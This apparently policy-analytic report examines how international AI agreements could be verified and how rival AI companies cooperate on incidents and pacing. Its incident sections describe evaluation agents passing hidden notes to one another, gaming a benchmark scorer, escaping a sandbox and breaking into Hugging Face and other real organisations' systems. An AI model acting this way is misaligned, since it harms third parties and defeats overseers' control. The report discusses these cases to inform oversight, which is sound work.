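A pre-release test covers only the model that a developer hands over. The developer may be training another one elsewhere, and a foreign government that has accepted limits on its own companies will want to know about it. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, has to establish whether such models exist without exposing trade secrets. This is difficult in AI because the best evidence of what a company has trained is its code, data and finished parameters, which rivals and foreign spies also want. Chemical manufacturers had a similar but milder worry, and international inspectors have visited their plants since 1997.

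### Inside a chemical plant

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections under the treaty that chemical companies helped to write. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains poisons, such as sarin, that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the ink solvent thiodiglycol, can help to make weapons but have some legitimate uses. Companies don't produce them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have big civilian markets. One of them is phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which manufacturers now use to make plastics.

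Companies report their activities to their own government, which sends declarations to the OPCW. Inspectors may visit any declared Schedule 1 site. According to Singapore Customs, a Schedule 2 plant can be inspected above 10 kilograms, one tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical, and a Schedule 3 plant above 200 tonnes. The 200-tonne threshold also applies to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Inspectors visit more often where the chemicals are more dangerous. The single small facility in which a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals is inspected twice a year on average, according to the American Chemical Society.

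Inspectors give two days' notice before a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant. They tour the site, compare the company's records with its declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 production. Singapore Customs tells companies that these visits are cooperative, not investigative. Under the managed-access rules, the host can cover equipment or withhold papers unrelated to the treaty. When inspectors analyze a sample, their instrument can compare it with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and display only the matches, so they learn whether a nerve-agent ingredient is present without learning what else the company makes.

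By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year, compared with a pre-pandemic norm of 241. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although India stressed the importance of keeping to 241 in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). The inspectors may not manage even 210. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that it would pause operational activities in December.

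Routine visits check what governments declare. If a member suspects another of cheating, the treaty lets it demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in the other's territory. The accused government can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit. As of October 2025, no member had ever requested one. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not request an inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a request in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that effect.

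Syria shows what can happen when a declaration is false. It joined the treaty in 2013, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it later documented numerous chemical attacks, some of which it attributed to Syrian forces. It now says the former government continually tried to mislead it about a secret programme. The inspectors were right to doubt the declaration, but they could not find everything while that government was in power. It fell in December 2024, and they are still looking.

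The record on secrecy is better. A 20-person Confidentiality Commission settles disputes about leaks, and according to the OPCW (2016) it had not had a case since 1997. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) describes the commission still practising on invented cases in 2024. This is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the disputes that the OPCW lists are between governments, or between a government and the organisation. A company would first have to persuade its government to complain, and it might never discover that a secret had leaked. In the one serious known breach, investigators found that two former inspectors had deliberately broken confidentiality, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. That case concerned an investigation of an alleged chemical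 attack in Syria, not a company's secrets.

### A training run of 10^26 operations

To see what an AI inspector could observe, take a developer that trains a model with 10^26 operations, California's compute threshold, in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs

10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second.

A chip that can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly an Nvidia H100, might average 40% of that in a long run, or 4 × 10^14. The developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Including servers, networking and cooling, each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, for a total of 45 megawatts, enough to supply more than 35,000 American homes.

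Researchers have proposed many ways to check an agreement on AI. Most fall into six layers:

| Check | What it would prove | What it would reveal | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns how many chips, and where they should be | The size of each owner's stock | Only as separate sales and export records |
| Declared data centres | Which large sites exist, once someone confirms the list | Location, capacity and plans to expand | No treaty requires it, but outsiders can already confirm many large sites |
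| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are there and working | Layout and network design, and research methods if inspectors question staff | Yes, for export controls |
| Outside observation of power use | Roughly how much equipment is running, and when | How busy the site is | Yes, but it cannot identify training |
| Mechanisms in the chips | Where a chip is, or how many operations it has done | Very little, if both sides trust the mechanism | Location checks are about a year away, and meters several years |
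| Checks on samples of work | Whether the chips did the work that the company declared | Code, data and parameters, unless a sealed machine makes the comparison | Only as proposals and small experiments |

### Counting the chips

A register is easiest to set up for new chips, because few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them. Existing chips are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips from public sources. Epoch AI identified which companies own 15.7 million of them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

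For an agreement on training runs, even a small gap in a chip register matters. The run in the example uses 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of the world's total. A register that missed only 1% of all chips would leave out about 200,000, enough for six such runs at once. Paper records alone won't close that gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on export documents as having low effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide who owns a company. It rates random return requests much higher. The authorities ask an owner at short notice to send back particular chips, which the owner can do only if it still has them.

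A data centre of 45 megawatts is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Cooling equipment distinguishes such a site from a warehouse, and analysts can often confirm the details from building permits and company documents. Requiring owners to declare these sites would therefore reveal few trade secrets. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

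Once inside, inspectors could count. With eight chips to a server, the example fills about 4,000 servers, and they would not need to open them all. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, checking 60 serial numbers at random would expose at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The count also lets inspectors calculate the most computation a site could do. Running nonstop at full speed for 90 days, 32,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors can establish this without seeing any code, so a limit on the number of chips at a site is much easier to verify than a limit on what the company does with them. But they can't tell from the count whether the chips trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered customers' questions.

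The US export-control agency, BIS, already uses site inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective but invasive and expensive. Inspectors can also be too trusting. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the alleged scheme included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the identity of everyone who hosts them and make sure the equipment works. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage.

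Between visits, cameras and guarded entrances could show whether anyone was moving chips in or out. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think joint monitoring of entrances would be feasible within two years, and cite similar arrangements under START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Most data centres already have fences and cameras, so the change would be letting foreigners watch the footage. The cameras could point at the racks and doors instead of at people's screens.

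AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes much further, proposing on-site inspectors who would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records and the right to question employees. It argues that this would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That is probably right for large runs at known sites, and the method needs no new technology. But inspectors who sit with researchers for months will learn which ideas worked and which failed, and a competitor might pay more for that knowledge than for a floor plan. Banks accept resident examiners, but those examiners work for the banks' own government.

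### Working out what the chips are doing

In the example, an electricity meter would show a fairly steady 45 megawatts for three months, about 300 times the average power used to train BLOOM, an open model released in 2022. A large training run could produce that reading, but so could a climate simulation or a popular chatbot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

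Measuring more signals makes AI training easier to recognise. Ansari cites software that recognised it with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model, by combining power use with network traffic and chip activity. The owners of those machines were not trying to mislead anyone, and researchers have not systematically tested such software on owners who are.

Even honest owners would set off many alarms. Suppose inspectors use the software on 1,000 weeks of records from various data centres, and 10 of those weeks contain prohibited training. If the software classifies 95% of each kind of week correctly, it will flag nine or ten of the prohibited weeks and about 50 of the 990 innocent ones, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. That is accurate enough for choosing which sites to visit, but far too inaccurate for accusing a country of cheating. If a false alarm leads to a closer inspection,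 an innocent company also loses some privacy.

Cloud companies' billing records would be more informative where they exist. A customer who rented the 32,000 chips would have used about 69 million chip-hours, which any provider would notice. Ansari considers these records usable now, but they don't cover developers that own their machines, and each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work.

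Mechanisms built into chips could avoid some of this guesswork. The one closest to being ready for use is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, and think it could be working in about a year. It gives no information about chips in a crate or warehouse, or about what a working chip is computing.

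Counting operations is harder. One design Ansari describes would scatter about 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip to stop it working when its authorised allowance ran out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that chips already have, but these were built to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

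A meter that reports only a total would reveal almost nothing about a model, but the worry is that the mechanism might do more than report. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but the suspicion alone was a problem. China would have a much better reason to object to a chip that really could stop when a foreign authority withheld its allowance. Ansari thinks the hardware only needs to show clearly when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since nobody can make hardware unbreakable.

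The last layer comes closest to showing what a chip was doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company declare its computing work and that trusted chips then rerun parts of it to see whether the results match. The arithmetic is the same as for the serial numbers. If 5% of the minutes in the 90-day run did not contain the declared work, rerunning 60 random minutes would expose this with a probability of about 95%. A trusted cluster a hundredth the size of the original would take about four days to rerun them, ignoring overheads. Rounding can make two runs of the same program on AI chips differ slightly, so the parties would also have to agree how close the results must be to count as a match.

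Rerunning declared work can't reveal work that the company left out. Baker and colleagues would therefore also attach devices vetted by both sides to the cables inside the data centre, to log random samples of the traffic and look for large undeclared jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic at the connection between the data centre and the outside world. The inspector's device would compute a hash of all that traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but can't practically be used to reconstruct it. Later, the company would have to show that its declared work produced the traffic. Until then, the inspector would have only the codes and the times.

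At that point, though, something has to handle the real code, data and parameters, which are a developer's most valuable assets. A sealed computer at the company's own site could do the comparison and report only whether the work matched, like the chemists' instrument that displays only treaty chemicals. The idea is promising, but each side would need to trust a computer that the other might have helped to build, and nobody has shown that it works on a frontier training run. The experiments are still small. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which approaches the problem through the electric current a chip draws, took its measurements on an Nvidia H200, while the example has 32,000 chips working together.

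For now, the methods that could work on a large training run rely heavily on people inspecting the site, while most of those that would protect secrets better need more research. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. How much this matters depends on how worried governments are. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who can't tell what a monitored site is doing can still have its power switched off. That would protect the company's secrets but hurt it badly if its work was harmless.

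### Where the chemical comparison fails

AI is easier to inspect than chemistry because there are fewer large sites and their owners have more money. If all 20.2 million frontier chips stood in data centres of 32,000 chips each, there would be about 630 sites, and 241 inspections a year would reach each one roughly every two and a half years. At around $30,000 per chip, the chips at one such site would cost nearly $1 billion, whereas the OPCW set aside about €33 million for verification worldwide in 2026. A fee of 1% of the chips' price would raise almost $10 million from each site. Charging owners would also make inspections less dependent on whether the United States had paid its dues.

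The differences that make AI harder to check are more serious. A chemist can identify the molecule in a sample, but a training run has no comparable signature. A run that produces a better programming assistant may use the same chips, the same power and almost the same code as one that produces a better hacking tool, and often a single run produces both. Checks on computing work can show that a company described its training honestly, but someone must still test the finished model to find out whether it is dangerous. An agreement that limits capabilities therefore requires much deeper access to a company than one that limits computing power.

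Chemicals are also physical, so inspectors can compare what entered a plant with what left it, and destroying a weapon eliminates it, as governments did with the 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. An AI model can be copied without changing the original. The parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 400 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete a forbidden model but could not establish that it was the only copy, so checks have to catch a prohibited training run before it finishes. Easy copying would also make a leak worse than in chemistry, because a spy who copies the parameters has the finished product, while one who learns the temperature of a reactor still has to build a factory.

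The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules could stay the same for a long time. Members first added to them in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, when they listed the Novichok nerve agents following the poisonings in England. A limit on AI training would become outdated much faster. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for earlier years, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today will take about 10,000 in 13 months. Satellites become unreliable for finding sites at around that size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. The panel could easily lower a limit, but each reduction would bring in smaller sites, which are harder to find.

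The chip meters may come too late to help much with this. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. Even if work started now, they wouldn't be ready until mid-2032 at the earliest. If the same halving rate continued until then, which it may well not, the model in the example would need only about a hundred of today's chips, or 13 servers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the number of chips needed shrinks. Tracking new chips from the factory holds up better because it follows each chip, whatever the size of the building it ends up in. However, it can't recover the chips that companies have already sold, and Nvidia is selling more every month.

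## Cooperation between competing AI companies on incidents and pace

Meters in chips and reliable checks on training runs are years away. Until then, AI companies can warn one another about accidents, and perhaps agree not to develop models faster than they can make them safe. Companies in nuclear power and DNA synthesis, two other dangerous industries, have policed one another for years, with rather different results in each.

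### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo warning that the same mistake at full power could be much worse. Nobody told the operators of similar plants. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

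American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It collects reports of faults from every plant and warns the others. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to watch each plant's operators work for roughly two weeks. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the executives know whose plants rated worst. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

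Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how far this pressure could go. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the utility's top management in a letter to its board, and the chairman and the president soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that INPO's influence depended heavily on having a regulator in the background. Peach Bottom fits that view, since INPO helped force out the plant's top management only after the regulator had acted.

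After the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It uses the same kind of peer review, but no worldwide regulator or insurer backs it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO shortened the maximum interval between reviews from six years to four. Peer review can also miss serious damage. INPO and the regulator both missed acid corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that it had eaten through the reactor's steel lid and left less than a centimetre of lining.

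Nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at one plant can close the rest. Most also sell electricity in different regions, so they don't lose customers by helping one another. AI companies also have some reason to worry about accidents at other companies, but they compete for the same customers, and a lesson about keeping an agent under control may also help a rival build a better agent.

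### DNA companies and the cost of screening

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. In 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check customers' identities and compare orders against a database of dangerous sequences. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

Screening gene orders costs money because harmless genes often resemble dangerous ones, and a biologist has to check the doubtful cases. Suppose software flags 5% of orders and each flagged order takes an hour of work costing $80, for an average of $4 per order. A gene of 1,000 letters cost about $500 in 2009, so the review would have added less than 1% to the price. At a more recent price of around $80, it adds 5%. A supplier that doesn't screen saves this money, delivers sooner, and gets any customer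 the careful suppliers turn away.

The voluntary system also has gaps among participating companies. In 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Cooperation has worked better for fixing a specific flaw. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. They worked with the software's makers for about ten months on a fix before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The repaired software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

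The US government tried to remove the advantage that suppliers of synthetic DNA gain by not screening orders. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, so the others would have lost some of their best customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise it. AI companies that take care face the same disadvantage as suppliers that screen.

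### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computers. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. By July 2026, there were still 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of them may have no solution. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. But they could fetch software through Artifactory, an internal service that was connected to the internet.

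OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and some got Artifactory to pass their requests to the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The staff who led the repair didn't know about the notes, so they fixed the service and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents stuck on ExploitGym had built a new message board out of folder names.

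*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so an agent could give the right answer without doing the task. But some agents had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. The group spent days trying to get round this check. Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. This work gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't perform the check.

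About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn more about the scorer. They started with users' login credentials already exposed online, then exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers and take a limited amount of private data. One agent paused after reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

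OpenAI uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI thinks the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. The danger was therefore greatest inside the company, where a new model had fewer safeguards than customers' models do.

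### How the incident became public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help but said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

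Disclosure came quickly, one day after discovery, but the details took longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions about the incident. OpenAI gave a technical talk in early August and published its full report on 26 August. For more than a month, other companies running similar tests had to guess which of their own systems might have the same weakness.

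OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate part of the incident during a total of six days at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, but nearly all their data came from a single week. They didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, so the public still depends on OpenAI and its advisers on those questions.

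### What other companies reported afterwards

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

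Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the contractor helping to run the tests, had left a connection open. In one run, the model published a malicious software package on a real public registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In another case, the older Opus 4.7 continued attacking a company after recognising that it was real. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this, though three accidents are not a controlled comparison.

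In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the large first review had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Having to assemble evidence for an outside investigator had helped the company find the incident before the investigator started work.

Meta then reported that one of its models, which staff had told to attack a fictional company, had broken into a real one with the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) traces the break-in to the same contractor's misconfiguration that Anthropic had described. Either company might have prevented some of these break-ins by noticing the problem earlier and telling the other. The British AISI also disclosed that an Anthropic model it was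 testing had created online profiles to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, which the developer did not accept.

Silence from the other developers is weak evidence that they had no incidents. KQED made this point in July about several companies, including Meta, which soon disclosed an incident of its own. The Decoder says METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

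Reporting a problem can also expose a company to legal action. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records. They were entitled to do so because the agents had broken into another company, but a developer that finds something similar and says nothing avoids this scrutiny. American aviation regulators partly solve this problem by waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

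### Channels for passing on warnings

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three kinds of information: flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act without human direction. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what recipients may do with this information. Members can use a rival's warning to improve their safeguards, tests or security, for example, but not to make a better product.

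The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and other material, and promises trials with frontier companies outside the Forum. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but doesn't say how many warnings its members exchanged or how quickly, so outsiders can't compare the sharing with INPO's work.

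The Hugging Face incident reflects poorly on the arrangement. Both OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's public announcement. If a private warning came first, it evidently didn't prompt a search. The delay also started inside OpenAI, which couldn't warn its rivals about something its own security staff hadn't heard. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May hadn't got the message to the people handling the July outage.

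The Forum separates voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice to a public authority, usually under a legal duty. It doesn't want sharing a concern with other companies to automatically trigger a duty to report it, because companies would then share less. That is probably right for near misses and early suspicions, but it is too lenient for an actual break-in, which companies could then keep among themselves.

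The legal definitions also have gaps. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could still be disputing whether an incident meets that test when the 15 days run out. METR wants companies to log every incident systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. The US and Chinese governments have also announced a channel between them for incidents.

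The White House has set up a different sort of exchange, a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle. It follows from the executive order of June 2026, and the Treasury leads it. Mayer Brown (2026) gives the launch date as 14 July, just after OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face. Advanced models can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, so AI developers, banks, hospitals and others need to avoid scanning the same programs twice and to decide what to fix first. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the clearinghouse's job as coordinating scans, confirming flaws and distributing patches.

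*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says the initiative has begun taking in and ranking security flaws, but gives no numbers. Gold Eagle could have helped circulate a patch for the Artifactory flaw, though its remit doesn't obviously include sharing the news that a thousand agents were cooperating to exploit the flaw.

### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's position

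In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry deliberately slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this, so it is better read as a statement of how worried he was than as a forecast.

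His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
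3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei doesn't propose to stop training models. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be very useful.

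OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It said it would pace capabilities "when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. This promise covers OpenAI's own conduct, and OpenAI decides when it applies. Both companies also endorsed an open letter from AI employees calling for the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 people had signed it by mid-September.

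Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that once companies agree in principle to pace AI development, they first have to decide what pacing means. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between current products and new systems. They also need a way to check compliance and a government willing to hold everyone to the agreement. Leicht thinks that if a single major developer stayed out, the risk would be almost as high as before.

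*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. To limit that speed, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop the next one. He would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

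The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model. But it would also slow research that makes AI safer or cheaper, unless someone worked out how to exempt that research.

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its models' parameters. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial"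 because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

It is substantial for Anthropic, but apparently not for the world. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The group also estimated what longer-lasting measures would do:

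| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027, for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's view of how quickly AI will speed up research. The comparison between the measures is more useful than any single number. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Lifland expects it to matter more than the six-week delay if the company continues it.

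The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the six-week delay. Its staff can use the time to test data and training methods on smaller models, so the big run should start in January with better data and methods than it would have had in November. The company therefore loses a good deal less than six weeks of progress.

The other reason is competition, which would limit the effect even if Anthropic stopped all its research. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability on 1 June, 11 June and 1 July. If the first loses 42 days, it gets there on 13 July, but the second still gets there on 11 June, so the world gains only ten days. If the second or third company waits instead, the world gains nothing, because the first still gets there on 1 June. The world gains the full 42 days only if all three wait.

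Anthropic's delay could still help even if it doesn't change when the first dangerous model arrives. If Anthropic uses the time to make its parameters much harder to steal, that protects people however fast OpenAI is moving. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could outlast the delay. And a company that has waited and survived commercially has a better case for asking others to wait than one that has only written about it.

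Lifland's group wants to go much further and pause AI research now while trying to negotiate an international agreement. It thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Both agree that governments should be able to block dangerous training and that a waiting period would help.

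### What competitors may agree under antitrust law

Anthropic can slow down by itself, but agreeing with a competitor to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition. Customers who win a private case can collect three times their losses.

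Agreements to exchange jailbreaks or test models together would normally fall under antitrust law's rule of reason, and a narrow one would probably be lawful. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law. An agreement to train or release models more slowly is riskier because it looks like a restriction on output.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement among AI companies to slow development from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the engineers had defended by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies would have to explain why their argument was different, because the claim that racing is dangerous is close to the one the engineers made.

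Legal uncertainty can also deter useful cooperation that a court would have allowed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, raises this concern about joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources. A coordinated pause is the hardest case. Lawfare quotes one market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The offer makes sense in an assurance game, where each side will be careful if it can see that the other is, but a plaintiff's lawyer might call it an invitation to collude.

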